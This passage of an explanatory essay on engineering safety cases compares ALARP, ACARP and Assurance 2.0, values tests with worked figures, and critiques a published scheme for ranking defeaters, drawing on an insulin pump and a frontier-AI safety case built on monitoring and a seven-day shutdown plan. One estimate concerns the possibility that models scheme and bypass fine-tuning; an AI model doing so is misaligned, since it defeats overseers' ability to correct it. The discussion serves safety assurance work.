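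The "high" level is closest to ACARP. The "critical" level is much stricter, and it is hard to see how any supplier could meet it. The same paper lists limits for every type of evidence suppliers might use. Mathematical analysis, for example, depends on an accurate model and accurate assumptions about the hardware. Combining several types of evidence can compensate for some of these limits but cannot eliminate uncertainty.

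If nobody can meet a requirement, suppliers may claim a certainty they don't have or classify their software one level lower. A more realistic reading of the requirement is that critical software needs a design in which no single doubtful claim can lead to disaster. Developers can't achieve this by gathering evidence alone.

### Four ways to deal with a deficit

Hawkins and colleagues list four remedies, which can be applied to the pump software that nobody has checked for infinite loops:

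- Change the design. A separate hardware timer cuts off the motor if the software hangs.
- Change the operation. The manufacturer restricts the pump to settings in which a nurse checks it regularly.
- Change the safety argument. The authors add an independent source of evidence, such as records from an earlier pump that runs the same routine.
- Generate more evidence for the confidence argument. The team extends its software tests to cover missing sensor readings.

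The timer and the nurse reduce the risk themselves, so ALARP applies to them directly, but the old records and the new tests help only if somebody acts on what they reveal. A developer who compares the price of a test with the size of the risk, as they would for the timer, will overestimate how much the test reduces that risk.

### What is a test worth?

An example with invented figures shows how to value a test. Suppose a safety claim has a 5% chance of being false, and a false claim will eventually cause harm costing 100 units. For 1 unit, the team can buy a test that catches 80% of false claims and never raises a false alarm. If the test finds a problem, the team can remove the harm completely with a repair costing 10 units.

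Without the test, the expected cost is 5% of 100, or 5. With the test, it has three parts:

- The test costs 1.
- There is a 4% chance that the claim is false and the test detects it. The team then pays 10 for the repair, which adds 0.4 on average.
- There is a 1% chance that the claim is false and the test misses it. The harm then costs 100, which adds 1 on average.

The total is 2.4, so the test saves 2.6. If it were free it would save 3.6, so that is the most worth paying for it. In general, the most worth paying for a test is p × s × (L − R), where p is the chance that the claim is false, s is the share of false claims that the test catches, L is the loss from the harm and R is the cost of the repair. Here that is 0.05 × 0.8 × (100 − 10), or 3.6. A perfect test would be worth 4.5, so under these assumptions no evidence about this claim can be worth more than that.

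The test is valuable only because the team can repair what it finds. Suppose the team runs the same test after building 10,000 pumps, when a repair costs 95 instead of 10. The test is just as accurate and the gap in knowledge is just as wide, but the test is now worth only 0.04 × 5, or 0.2, and is no longer worth buying. If the repair costs more than 100, the team would rather pay for the harm, and the test is worth nothing by this calculation. This is why it mattered that the pump's developers found the missing allergic reactions early.

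If a faulty oracle means that the test catches only 20% of false claims, the test is worth 0.9, which is less than its price. False alarms also reduce a test's value. If the original test flags one true claim in ten as false, the team pays for unnecessary repairs 9.5% of the time, and the test's value falls from 3.6 to 2.65.

The 5% is the weakest figure, since it is partly a guess, often by the people who made the claim. The test is worth its cost of 1 if the probability is above about 1.4%. A team would therefore skip the test if it estimated 1% and run it if it estimated 2%, but few engineers could defend one estimate over the other. HSE asks employers to vary the assumptions in a cost-benefit analysis, particularly when they use it to argue against a precaution, and says the analysis cannot be the sole argument. Both rules suit deficits because the answer often depends on the least certain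 number.

Another limit of this calculation is that it counts only the developer's decision to repair, but a test can change other people's decisions. A regulator may refuse to approve the pump without it, a hospital may restrict how staff use the pump, and another manufacturer may learn that its own product has the same flaw. In *Edwards*, the owner had to prove that a precaution was not reasonably practicable, so evidence also matters to whoever judges that defence. The value of a test depends on all the decisions it could change, and if nobody can name any, that is a strong reason to leave the gap open.

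### What happens with a disproportion factor?

Suppose that the team weights the comparison towards safety by a factor of 3, as ALARP requires it to favour safety. The simplest method is to multiply the test's value of 3.6 by 3, which gives a maximum price of 10.8. A test priced at 8 would be too expensive on an ordinary cost-benefit comparison, but with the factor the team should buy it.

This method is slightly inaccurate, because the 3.6 already has the cost of repairs subtracted, and ALARP gives extra weight to the risk but not to the cost. The test prevents harm worth 4 on average. Multiplying this by 3 gives 12, and subtracting the average repair cost of 0.4 leaves a maximum price of 11.6 for the test.

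A more serious problem is that the team may not need the test at all. Suppose it can make the repair without knowing whether the claim is false. This is often true of a hardware timer, which stops the motor whatever made the software hang. The repair costs 10 and removes an expected harm of 5, so on an ordinary comparison it is not worth making without the test. With a factor of 3, the harm counts as 15, and the team has to make the repair even if it never runs the test.

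The test can still save money by showing that the repair is unnecessary. If the team tests first and repairs only when it finds a problem, the repairs cost 0.4 on average and the missed problems count as 3, for a total of 3.4. Repairing without testing costs 10. The test is therefore worth up to 6.6, much less than 10.8.

A factor of 10 removes all of the test's value, because the team should then repair the system whatever the test finds. After a clean result, the chance that the claim is false is still 0.01 / 0.96, or about 1.04%. The harm now counts as 1,000, so the remaining risk counts as about 10.4, which is more than the repair.

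| Disproportion factor | Maximum price if the team multiplies the test's value by the factor | Maximum price if the team can also repair without testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 7.2 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 10.8 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 36 | 0 |

These results depend on the invented figures, and in particular on the assumption that the repair works without anyone finding the fault first and creates no new danger. Many repairs don't meet these conditions. Nobody can fix an infinite loop without finding it, and ONR warns that a safety measure can introduce risks of its own, for example by activating when it shouldn't. A timer that stops the motor too readily could leave a patient without insulin. When repairing a fault without finding it is impossible or dangerous, giving more weight to safety does make evidence more valuable.

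Still, the example shows a weakness in treating confidence like risk. Under ACARP, a more serious deficit seems to require more spending on confidence. But a team that is seriously worried about a claim may do better to stop investigating it and change the system so that the claim no longer matters. A good rule would have the team compare all four remedies, including the two that leave the gap in knowledge unchanged. The calculation also assumes that people can put a sensible price on the harm, which is much harder if the harm could be catastrophic.

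### The stricter rule in Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 starts from the doubt instead of the cost. Once someone raises a defeater against a claim, the claim stays unsupported until the team deals with the defeater in one of three ways. The team can refute it, for example with an analysis showing that the pump's loop always exits. It can repair the system or the argument so that the defeater no longer applies. Or it can accept the defeater as a residual doubt after assessing its risk. Bloomfield and Rushby allow people to judge a doubt acceptable or unavoidable, but the judgement must be deliberate and recorded in the safety case.

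A doubt can end up as residual for three different reasons:

- Its risk is small. The missing room temperature in the drop report is unlikely to matter to any patient.
- Nobody can resolve it. The completeness of the pump's hazard list is a doubt of this kind.
- Somebody could resolve it, but the price is too high. An exhaustive analysis of the hardware timing might take two years.

When a doubt is expensive to resolve, Assurance 2.0 and ACARP can lead to the same result by different reasoning. For example, two doubts about the pump might pose the same moderate risk, but one would cost 1 unit to resolve and the other 50. Under ACARP, the team resolves the cheap one and leaves the expensive one open because the cost of resolving it would be out of proportion to the risk. Under Assurance 2.0, that cost does not support the claim. The team has to state that the claim may be false, assess what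 would happen if it were, and find somebody willing to accept that risk. If somebody does, the pump goes on sale with the same doubt unresolved as under ACARP.

Writing "We accept this risk, for these reasons" in a safety case puts the danger first and lets a regulator disagree with the decision directly, whereas "Resolving this doubt would cost too much" leaves the reader to work out how dangerous the doubt is. The first wording is better because a high cost is no evidence that a claim is true, which is easy to forget when a budget is nearly exhausted.

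ACARP also has an advantage, because its central question, whether the team could reasonably do more, may lead an assessor to an easy test that nobody had thought of. A team using Assurance 2.0 could accept a doubt because its risk is fairly low, even though an afternoon's work would have removed it. ALARP's presumption would rule this out, since the team would have to explain why it did not do the work. A sensible procedure would require the team to assess the risk of each accepted doubt and state the effort needed to resolve it. It would also require somebody to review the accepted doubts together, because several tolerable doubts may be intolerable in combination.

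The two methods can also start from different lists of deficits. An ACARP assessment covers any gap in knowledge, while the stricter rule in Assurance 2.0 applies only to doubts that somebody has stated. What the stricter rule covers therefore depends on which doubts the reviewers raise.

### Gaps that are cheap to close but trivial

The rules give different answers about small gaps. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a claim has a 5% chance of being false, the harm would cost only 2, and a repair costs 0.5. A test that catches 80% of false claims is then worth 0.06. If the test costs 0.02, the team should buy it. Gross disproportion alone would lead to the same conclusion, because the test costs less than it is worth.

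Under ACARP, the team may stop before doing this calculation. The expected harm is 0.1, a fiftieth of the harm in the main example, and an assessor could reasonably call the deficit broadly acceptable, in which case no further work is necessary. The lower limit exists because a safety case may contain hundreds of gaps like this, and most don't justify the time it would take to estimate a probability, a loss and a repair cost for each. People disagree about where the limit lies. The UK government has asked an expert panel to clarify what regulators should expect of nuclear operators whose risks are already below the broadly acceptable level.

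Assurance 2.0 has no such limit once somebody has stated the doubt. The team has to refute it, repair the problem or record its acceptance with an assessment of the risk. Recording a trivial doubt may take longer than resolving it. If the drop report omits the room temperature, asking the tester takes five minutes, while drafting, reviewing and approving a residual doubt might take an hour. The strict rule therefore has a practical, perhaps unintended, benefit, because the easiest way to deal with a trivial gap is to close it when that can be done quickly. If closing it would take a week, a single line in the record should be enough.

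## How can deficits be ranked?

A safety case may contain hundreds of open deficits, and no team can work on all of them at once. Engineers usually choose the order by judgement. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Steve Barrett and colleagues proposed a more formal procedure that produces a numerical score. The score is strange in some simple cases, mostly because the procedure adds quantities it should multiply.

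### Two questions about importance

A deficit matters more the more the safety case depends on the claim it affects, and the more that claim depends on the missing knowledge. Engineers can judge the first by supposing that the claim is false and tracing what else fails. They can judge the second by supposing that the missing evidence turned out as badly as it plausibly could, and asking whether they would still believe the claim. The table applies both questions to the insulin pump.

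| Deficit | Does the case need the claim? | Does the claim need the missing knowledge? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has analysed whether the dose routine can hang, and the pump has no separate timer | Yes, because a hang could cause an overdose | Yes, because nothing else supports the claim |
| The same analysis is missing, but the pump has a well-tested timer | Much less, because the timer would cut off the motor | Yes |
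| The team has lost the minutes of one of its 12 hazard meetings | Yes, because the whole argument relies on the hazard list | Barely, because the list itself survives |
| The drop report omits the room temperature | Barely | Barely |

Only the top deficit is urgent, although two others also get a "yes". If either answer is "barely", the deficit is minor, however strong the other answer is. Importance therefore behaves like a product rather than a sum, because one factor near zero makes the result small.

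Many industries already rank parts of a system by "integrity level". IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four levels. At level 4, a function that runs continuously may fail dangerously no more than once in 100 million hours, and at level 1 no more than once in 100,000 hours. Engineers choose the level based on how much risk the function has to remove.

The level is a reasonable proxy for how much the case depends on a claim, but not for how much the claim depends on the missing knowledge. Two gaps in the evidence for the same level 4 function get the same rank, even if one is a missing analysis and the other is a missing date.

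A high level also does not mean that anyone has demonstrated the failure rate. Habli, Hawkins and Kelly explain in *Software safety* (2010) that testing before release can generally demonstrate rates of about one failure in 1,000 to 10,000 hours. The most critical airliner software corresponds to one failure in a billion flying hours, and they cite an estimate that measuring this rate by testing would take 114,155 years. So at higher levels, developers follow a stricter process instead of demonstrating the rate.

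The strictness of the process varies in a revealing way. Rushby (2017) lists the objectives that developers must meet under DO-178C, the guidelines for airliner software:

| Software level | Objectives | Objectives that require independence |
|---|---|---|
| A (most critical) | 71 | 33 |
| B | 69 | 21 |
| C | 62 | 8 |
| D | 26 | 5 |

Between levels A and C, the total falls by only nine, but the number that require independence, such as a check by someone other than the developer, falls by 25. Developers at the middle levels therefore mainly do less independent checking. Rushby argues that if level A gives a compelling case, the lower levels must give a less compelling one, and that engineers need some measure of the difference. That need is one reason for quantifying confidence.

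Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, have a further motive. When Barrett and colleagues wrote in February 2025, frontier AI had no standard specifying how much assurance a given level of risk required, so developers had to work it out themselves.

### Logic first, large repairs next, then a score

Barrett and colleagues rank defeaters, so a deficit enters their procedure only after somebody has stated it as a reason for doubt. They list eight factors that affect the order, such as how likely the defeater is to hold up, how high in the argument it strikes, and whether the investigation needs experts or computing power that will be available only briefly. They then reduce these factors to a procedure with three steps:

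1. Deal with defeaters that threaten the logic of the argument, such as a challenge to a reasoning step.
2. Deal with defeaters that would require wide changes to the system or the argument if investigation sustained them.
3. Score the remaining defeaters and investigate those with the highest scores first.

Logic comes first because evidence is wasted if the reasoning it supports is faulty. Large repairs come next because they can invalidate work the team has already done. For example, if a developer has to retrain a model, it may have to repeat every test of the old version.

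Both rules are sensible defaults, but neither accounts for effort. A team that followed them literally would spend six months on a subtle flaw in its reasoning before spending an afternoon on a test that might refute the whole case. A team should do very quick checks first, even when the rules rank them lower.

The score in the last step is:

score = (w₁ × probability + w₂ × impact) / (w₃ × effort)

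"Probability" is the estimated chance that investigation will sustain the defeater. "Impact" is how much confidence in the top claim would rise if investigation refuted it. "Effort" is the team's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how much work the investigation would take compared with the others. The team chooses the three weights in advance.

### Seven components of a shutdown plan

Barrett and colleagues test their procedure on part of a safety case about cyber misuse. The case makes an inability argument, which means it argues that a model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm. Nobody can test a model for kinds of attack that nobody has thought of, so the case also relies on a plan to switch the model off. The claim is that the developer can detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. Three smaller claims support it:

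- Monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day.
- The developer updates the safety case within five days of detection.
- The developer takes the model offline within one day of the safety case's main claim becoming false.

These limits already add up to seven days, so the argument also needs the claim that each step starts as soon as the last one ends. A reviewer who doubts this claim is challenging the argument's reasoning, and the three-step procedure puts that doubt before any doubt about monitoring or shutdown.

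Each smaller claim has two confidence figures. One is for the claim given its evidence, and the other is for a "side claim" about that evidence, for example that a shutdown drill was realistic. All the figures are hypothetical.

| Part of the plan | Claim given its evidence | Side claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Update | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Shutdown | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
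| No delay between steps | – | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If the seven components are independent, the probability that all are true is the product of their probabilities. Multiplying the last column gives 0.17, although every component is at least 0.6.

The other method, the "sum of doubts", adds up the doubt in each component, which is one minus the confidence in it. The claim is true if all seven components are true, so the chance that it is false is at most the chance that at least one component is false. That chance cannot exceed the sum of the doubts, because the sum counts cases with several false components more than once. Confidence in the claim is therefore at least one minus the total doubt. Here the doubts are 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to 1.5. One minus 1.5 is negative, so the method guarantees only that confidence is at least zero.

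The derivation of this bound doesn't require independence, although Barrett and colleagues say the bound assumes it. Suppose an argument has two components with doubts of 0.1 and 0.2, so the bound is 0.7. If the components are never both false, the chance that both are true is 0.7. If they are independent, it is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. If the second is false whenever the first is, it is 0.8. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) identify the bound as the Fréchet lower bound, a standard result that needs no assumptions about dependence.

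They also show that the product is exact for this plan if each figure means confidence that a step works *given* that the earlier steps have worked. They calculate 21.8% because they omit the 0.8 for the claim about delays, and including it gives about 17% again.

That figure is the chance that everything in the argument is true, not the chance that the model is offline within a week. If detection takes two days, the update three and the shutdown one, the developer still finishes in six days, even though the claim about detection is false.

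### Scoring two defeaters

The plan has two defeaters. D1 is evidence that past attacks went unnoticed for weeks, which casts doubt on detection within a day. D2 is evidence that managers under pressure to keep the system running did not follow the shutdown procedure.

Barrett and colleagues assume that refuting D1 would raise the 0.6 for detection to 0.85, and that refuting D2 would raise the 0.8 for shutdown to 0.9. Refuting D1 would then raise the product from 0.17 to 0.25, while refuting D2 would raise it to 0.20. They report the gains as 0.08 and 0.03, but they subtracted rounded figures. Without this early rounding, the gains are 0.073 and 0.022.

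With all the weights set to 1, the scores are:

| Defeater | Probability | Impact as reported | Effort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1: attacks go unnoticed | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.6 | 1.38 |
| D2: managers keep the model running | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.8 | 0.85 |

D1 therefore comes first, and correcting the rounding doesn't change that. But the team may not have needed a score to rank the two. The suggested repair for D1 is to reduce the model's ability to carry out new kinds of attack and then gather new evidence, while the repair for D2 is to put an independent authority in charge of shutdown. Barrett and colleagues judge the two changes to be similarly challenging. However, only the change to the model could invalidate earlier tests of it, so the rule about large repairs arguably puts D1 first already.

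A more basic problem with the impact figures is that they assume a claim becomes more credible when it survives a challenge. The starting value of 0.17 is supposed to ignore both defeaters, so refuting D1 might only remove an objection and leave confidence where it started. D1's impact would then be zero. Barrett and colleagues say they don't know which view is right.

Impact also depends on the method of calculation. Under the sum of doubts, refuting D1 lowers the total doubt from 1.5 to 1.25, and refuting D2 lowers it to 1.4. Both totals are still above 1, so the guaranteed confidence stays at zero and neither defeater has any impact.

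Under the product method, a defeater's place in the argument does not affect the result. Refuting D1 multiplies the result by 0.85 / 0.6, or about 1.42, whatever the other six figures are. The method treats every component as equally necessary, so it cannot show how much the safety case depends on a particular claim, which is half of what a ranking should capture.

### Where the formula goes wrong

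Changing the weight on effort, w₃, does not change the ranking. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a team with few resources might give effort more weight, but doubling w₃ halves every score. A team that cares more about effort could square it instead. For example, if two defeaters have numerators of 0.9 and 0.4 and efforts of 0.5 and 0.25, their scores are 1.8 and 1.6. With effort squared, the scores become 3.6 and 6.4, so the defeater that takes less effort to investigate moves ahead.

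Another flaw is that probability far outweighs impact. In the example, the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.65 while the impacts are below 0.1, so the impacts barely affect the scores. Suppose there is a third defeater, A, that names are misspelled somewhere in thousands of archived incident reports. This is probably true but doesn't matter. With a probability of 0.9, an impact of 0 and an effort of 0.6, A scores 1.5 and ranks above D1.

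Giving impact a weight of 2 puts D1 narrowly ahead, at 1.52. But if checking the names took half the effort, A would score 3, and D1 would overtake it only if the weight on impact exceeded 13. No fixed weight solves this problem, because the formula adds probability and impact. Multiplying them would give A a score of zero.

Barrett and colleagues notice that the impacts in their example are about a tenth the size of the probabilities, and they advise teams to test how sensitive the ranking is to the weights. Such a test would reveal that the probabilities outweigh the impacts, but it wouldn't show that the weight on effort has no effect or that adding is the wrong operation.

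Multiplying probability by impact would still leave a mismatch, because probability is the chance that the defeater is sustained and impact is the gain if it is refuted. A defeater that is 95% likely to be sustained would therefore get most of its credit for that likelihood and the rest for a gain that will probably not happen.

The formula makes more sense if the aim is to find a fatal flaw as quickly as possible. If every sustained defeater would stop the project, the team should ignore impact and rank by probability divided by effort. Investigating D1 first takes 0.6 units of effort, plus 0.8 in the 25% of cases where D1 is not sustained, for an average of 0.8. Investigating D2 first takes 1.01 on average. Under Assurance 2.0, a sustained defeater does block the case until somebody repairs it, so a team may reasonably want early warning. But most sustained defeaters lead to repairs, some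 of which matter far more than others.

### Ranking by expected benefit

Ranking defeaters by the expected rise in confidence instead would score them all at zero, because a team cannot expect an investigation to raise its confidence on average, as the control flow example showed.

The earlier calculation of a test's worth is a better basis for ranking. A simple version assumes that the investigation always gives the right answer and that the team cannot make the repair without it. The expected benefit is then the probability that the defeater is sustained, multiplied by the difference between the loss the repair prevents and the cost of the repair. Deficits can be ranked by this benefit per unit of effort.

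The losses and repair costs in the next table are invented. The potential loss is 70 for both D1 and D2, but retraining a model costs far more than setting up an independent authority. Defeater B is new. It is the claim that an attacker could silence the monitoring altogether, which is unlikely but would cause a very large loss.

| Defeater | Probability | Loss | Repair | Effort | Expected benefit per unit of effort | Published score |
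|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: attacker silences monitoring | 0.05 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.6 | 75 | 0.22 |
| D2: managers keep the model running | 0.65 | 70 | 10 | 0.8 | 49 | 0.85 |
| D1: attacks go unnoticed | 0.75 | 70 | 55 | 0.6 | 19 | 1.38 |
| A: misspelled names | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.50 |

The published score, which here gives B the same impact as D1, produces the reverse order. Other figures would bring the two rankings closer together, but cases like B will recur because the published formula has no term for the size of the harm, so it ranks an unlikely disaster below a likely nuisance.

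The ranking changes if the team can make a repair without investigating first. Setting up the independent authority costs 10 and prevents an expected loss of 0.65 × 70, or 45.5, so the team should do it straight away. Investigating D2 could then save only the cost of an unnecessary repair, which is 3.5 on average, or about 4 per unit of effort. D2 therefore drops from second to third in the queue for investigation.

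Expected benefit is harder to estimate than the published score because it requires a figure for the loss. Teams that can't quantify the harm can still use broad bands, such as "minor injury" and "several deaths", and ask within each band which defeaters are likely, easy to investigate and worth repairing. The formula also treats each defeater separately. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that real defeaters may depend on one another, and that their procedure would have to be extended to account for this.

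### Can anyone trust the numbers?

Every ranking of this kind needs probabilities. Barrett and colleagues tried getting them from a language model. They ran 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model whose training data ended in October 2023, each in the role of an expert such as an economist or a policy analyst. The copies estimated a probability, received a summary of the group's answers and estimated again, for up to five rounds. This imitates the Delphi method, in which human experts revise their forecasts after seeing their colleagues' forecasts.

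On 100 forecasting questions about events after the model's training data ended, the group's probabilities matched the actual frequency of events more closely than forecasts from the website Metaculus did. The researchers call this result preliminary and say it applies only to the questions they selected.

They then asked about eight defeaters from the cyber safety case. Seven of the estimates fell between 62% and 73%. The eighth, for the suggestion that models scheme and bypass fine-tuning (further training after the main training), was 19%. Over ten runs, the estimates typically varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points. But this consistency doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, especially when all 50 "experts" are copies of one model. The seven estimates are also too close together to help much with ranking. The highest is only 1.18 times the lowest, whereas the effort for D2 was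 1.33 times that for D1, so in practice a rough guess about effort would often decide the order.

Graydon and Holloway give broader reasons for caution in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016). Working at NASA, they reviewed 12 ways of calculating confidence in a safety argument. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or related methods, and one used weighted averages. For each method, they tried to reproduce the published example, then varied it to look for an implausible answer. They found implausible answers for nine of the 12. The other three could not be tested this way, because two had no example that could be replicated and the third had an example that was unsuitable for the purpose.

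Bloomfield and Rushby describe several of the failures:

- An argument rests on 20 claims, 19 of them strong and one very weak. The calculated confidence is still high, because the strong claims outweigh the weak one.
- Confidence that a hazard list is complete drops from 99.9% to 0.01%. Confidence that the system is safe barely moves, from about 90.0% to 86.4%.
- An argument averages two claims, with confidence of 95% and 50%, to get 72.5%. Somebody splits the stronger claim into ten smaller ones, each also at 95%, and the average rises to 90.9% although nobody has learned anything.

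The product method avoids the first two failures, since one very low figure pulls the result down. It has the opposite problem with splitting. If a team splits a 95% claim into ten claims and gives each 95%, the product falls to about 60%. Each claim would need about 99.5% to keep the product at 95%, and few engineers can reliably tell 99.5% from 95%.

For the same reason, thorough arguments look weak. Barrett and colleagues calculate that, by either method, 95% confidence in the seven-part shutdown plan requires about 99.3% confidence in every component. If doubts are summed, an argument with 70 components would need about 99.93% in each to reach the same overall confidence. They conclude that such figures are useful for comparing arguments, but that confidence in a full safety case could easily come out at zero.

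There was also little evidence that any of the 12 methods works. Graydon and Holloway found one experiment, in which 31 master's students rated arguments on a five-point scale. The method's answers typically differed from the students' by 0.66 to 1.10 points, but the researchers had used the same students' answers to tune the method. Graydon and Holloway also found a survey of 21 safety experts who had watched a presentation about another method. Thirteen agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, and eight were neutral. Neither study shows that a method gives correct answers about real systems. Graydon and Holloway concluded that all such methods need further validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system.

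Many practitioners also doubt quantitative methods. Of the 19 people whom Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed, 13 viewed these methods negatively and only one viewed them positively.

The best argument for using numbers is that words can be more misleading. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, which contributed to its failure. But they also note that before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the uncertainty, even though engineers had serious concerns about the shuttle's seals in cold weather.

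They no longer recommend the product or the sum of doubts for general use, because both give low answers that hardly reflect the form of the argument. They now choose the calculation to fit the reasoning. Suppose that testing gives 95% confidence in a claim and an independent code analysis gives 90%. If either is enough to establish the claim, it is in doubt only when both fail, so confidence is 1 − 0.05 × 0.10, or 99.5%. If the claim needs both, confidence is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%.

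How the evidence combines makes a large difference to a ranking. Raising confidence in the code analysis from 90% to 95% adds 4.75 percentage points to confidence in the claim when the claim needs both kinds of evidence, but only 0.25 points when either kind would be enough. The same improvement has 19 times the effect in the first case, so a team has to understand how its evidence combines before it scores any deficits.

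Bloomfield and Rushby believe that Assurance 2.0 avoids NASA's objections, because assessors check the logic and resolve every defeater before they calculate anything. An argument with one very weak claim would fail at that stage. This is a fair defence of using numbers on a finished safety case, but it doesn't cover ranking, since a team ranks defeaters while they are still open. Even for finished cases, Bloomfield and Rushby (2026) keep logic and challenge as the main tests in the March version of their report, and recommend numbers for secondary purposes, such as weighing cost against confidence.

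Numbers are most useful as a check on judgement. A team can write down its ranking, estimate the figures roughly, and check how wrong those estimates would have to be to change the order. In the expected-benefit table, D1 overtakes D2 if retraining the model costs less than 31, rather than the assumed 55. If the engineers are sure that it costs more than 31, they can stop arguing about the order. If they aren't sure, the best next step may be a quick estimate of the retraining cost.

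## What changes when deficits add up or share a cause?

The methods described so far mostly judge deficits one at a time. A team can make a reasonable decision about each deficit and still produce a safety case that deserves little confidence, because small doubts accumulate and several doubts can share a cause. All probabilities in this section are illustrative.

### How small doubts accumulate

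Suppose a safety case needs twenty claims to be true, and the team has accepted a 1% doubt about each. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all twenty claims are true is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Even if the doubts are dependent, the chance is at least 80%, by the sum-of-doubts bound. With 69 such claims and independent doubts, the chance falls to about 50%.

The team may have been right to accept each doubt, but nobody decided to accept a total doubt of 18%. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore separate "negligible" doubts, which stay harmless even in large numbers, from "minor" ones, which are harmless alone but may together exceed the threshold for concern. Their example is an automatic code checker that leaves some questions for human reviewers. Ten such questions might be acceptable, but not 100. If the doubts are independent and 1% each, ten leave about 90% confidence and 100 leave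 about 37%.

One safeguard is to set a budget for total doubt. If the team will tolerate 5%, it can accept five doubts of 1% or fifty of 0.1%. A sixth doubt of 1% would exceed the budget and require a decision about the whole case. Since few engineers can tell a 0.1% doubt from a 1% doubt, limiting the number of minor doubts may work better than limiting their sum.

Adding doubts up makes sense only if the argument needs every claim. Bloomfield and Rushby combine three claims with confidence of about 90%, 85% and 80%, and get an overall confidence between 55% and 99.7%, depending on how the claims relate. For claims about separate hazards, they recommend an average weighted by each hazard's share of the concern. Twenty equally important hazards at 99% each would then give 99%, rather than the 82% produced by multiplying them.

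If the hazards arise equally often, 99% is the chance that the designers have dealt with the next one to arise. The chance that they have dealt with all of them is 82%. A patient who wears an insulin pump for years may meet many of its hazards, so the 82% figure is more relevant to a claim that the pump is safe.

### Doubts with a common cause

Suppose engineers run two different tests of the pump's software on the same patient simulator. The simulator has a 5% chance of being unsound, in which case both tests miss a certain fault. Otherwise, each test has a 10% chance of missing that fault, independently of the other.

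If we ignore doubt about the simulator, the chance that both tests miss the fault is 10% of 10%, or 1%. If we include the 5% doubt about the simulator, the chance is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05, or about 6%. A third test on the same simulator reduces this only to 5.1%, and no number of further tests can bring it below 5%. Halving the doubt about the simulator instead reduces it to 3.5%. A similar limit applies to evaluations of an AI model that all share one proxy for the real task.

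*On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) describes how doubt about an assumption limits the confidence a single argument can provide. If a protection system handles 4,603 test demands without failing, engineers can be 99% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands, provided that the tests are representative of real use. If they are only 99% sure that the tests are representative, their doubt about the failure rate rises from 1% to about 2%. More tests of the same kind can't reduce it below 1%.

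A separate argument with different assumptions can help. Bloomfield and Littlewood consider two arguments that each give 90% confidence if their assumptions are true, and they put the chance that each set of assumptions is false at 10%. One argument alone then gives 81%. The benefit of adding the other depends on how often both sets of assumptions are false together:

| Chance that both sets of assumptions are false | Confidence from the two arguments |
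|---|---|
| 10% (they always fail together) | 81% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 1% (as rare as if they were independent) | 89.1% |
| 0% | 90% |

The result never exceeds 90% because the calculation cautiously treats two sound arguments as no more convincing than one. If two sound arguments instead made the claim certain, the result would be 97.2% when the assumptions are independent.

Independence is hard to achieve, even among people who check one another's work. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite a study of physicists' measurements of constants such as the speed of light, which found that a worldwide community was still overconfident about the accuracy of its measurements despite more than a century of work.

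Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, model a more specific link between two safety arguments. One argument relies on tests, which need a correct oracle to judge the results. The other relies on a mathematical check that the software meets its specification, and that specification must be correct. An error in the specification may also mislead the people who write the oracle. In one example, each argument alone leaves a 12% doubt, and together they leave 4.5%. Multiplying the doubts as if independent would give 1.4%.

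In another example, a favourable result lowers confidence. Confidence starts at 80%, and 10,006 tests without a failure raise it to 99.96%. It then falls to 96.7% when the mathematical check succeeds.

In Littlewood and Wright's example, a successful check raises the probability that the specification is wrong from about 0.04% to 3.7%. In the model, the software has only about a 1% chance of being perfect even if the specification is correct, so a check against a correct specification would usually fail, whereas a check against an incorrect one always succeeds. Littlewood and Wright doubt that real experts would hold all the beliefs in this example, and they don't say whether the effect occurs in practice. Still, a team should ask whether a favourable result would also be likely if something were wrong.

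### When can other evidence make up for a gap?

A team often leaves a deficit open because evidence elsewhere in the safety case covers it. Hawkins and colleagues allow this if the team justifies it in the confidence argument for the whole case. They also advise checking whether separate lines of argument share a deficit. The reviewer of a single claim can't do either, because both depend on evidence that supports other claims.

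Compensation is legitimate only if the other evidence can expose the error in question and can still do so once the error has occurred. In the pump example, testing meets both conditions for a corrupted design document only if the expected test results come from a source other than that document.

The danger is greatest when two arguments depend on each other. Suppose the team accepts the doubt about the design document because testing would reveal an error. Elsewhere in the safety case, it accepts the expected test results without a check because they come from the same document, which has been approved. Each justification sounds reasonable alone, but together they leave the dose limit unchecked.

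Two sources can still support each other if somebody compares them. Suppose two engineers independently record the pump's maximum dose, each has a 10% chance of getting it wrong, and two wrong records match one time in ten. If the records match, the chance that they are wrong is 0.001 / 0.811, or about 0.1%. If one engineer copied the other's record, the match adds no evidence and the chance is still 10%.

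To find circular justifications, a team can draw an arrow from each accepted deficit to the evidence that compensates for it, and from that evidence to the accepted deficits in it. If the arrows form a loop, the team needs evidence from outside the loop. The team can also use the drawing to see when many deficits depend on a single test, because it must reconsider all those deficits if the test turns out to be flawed.

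### Why ALARP fails hazard by hazard

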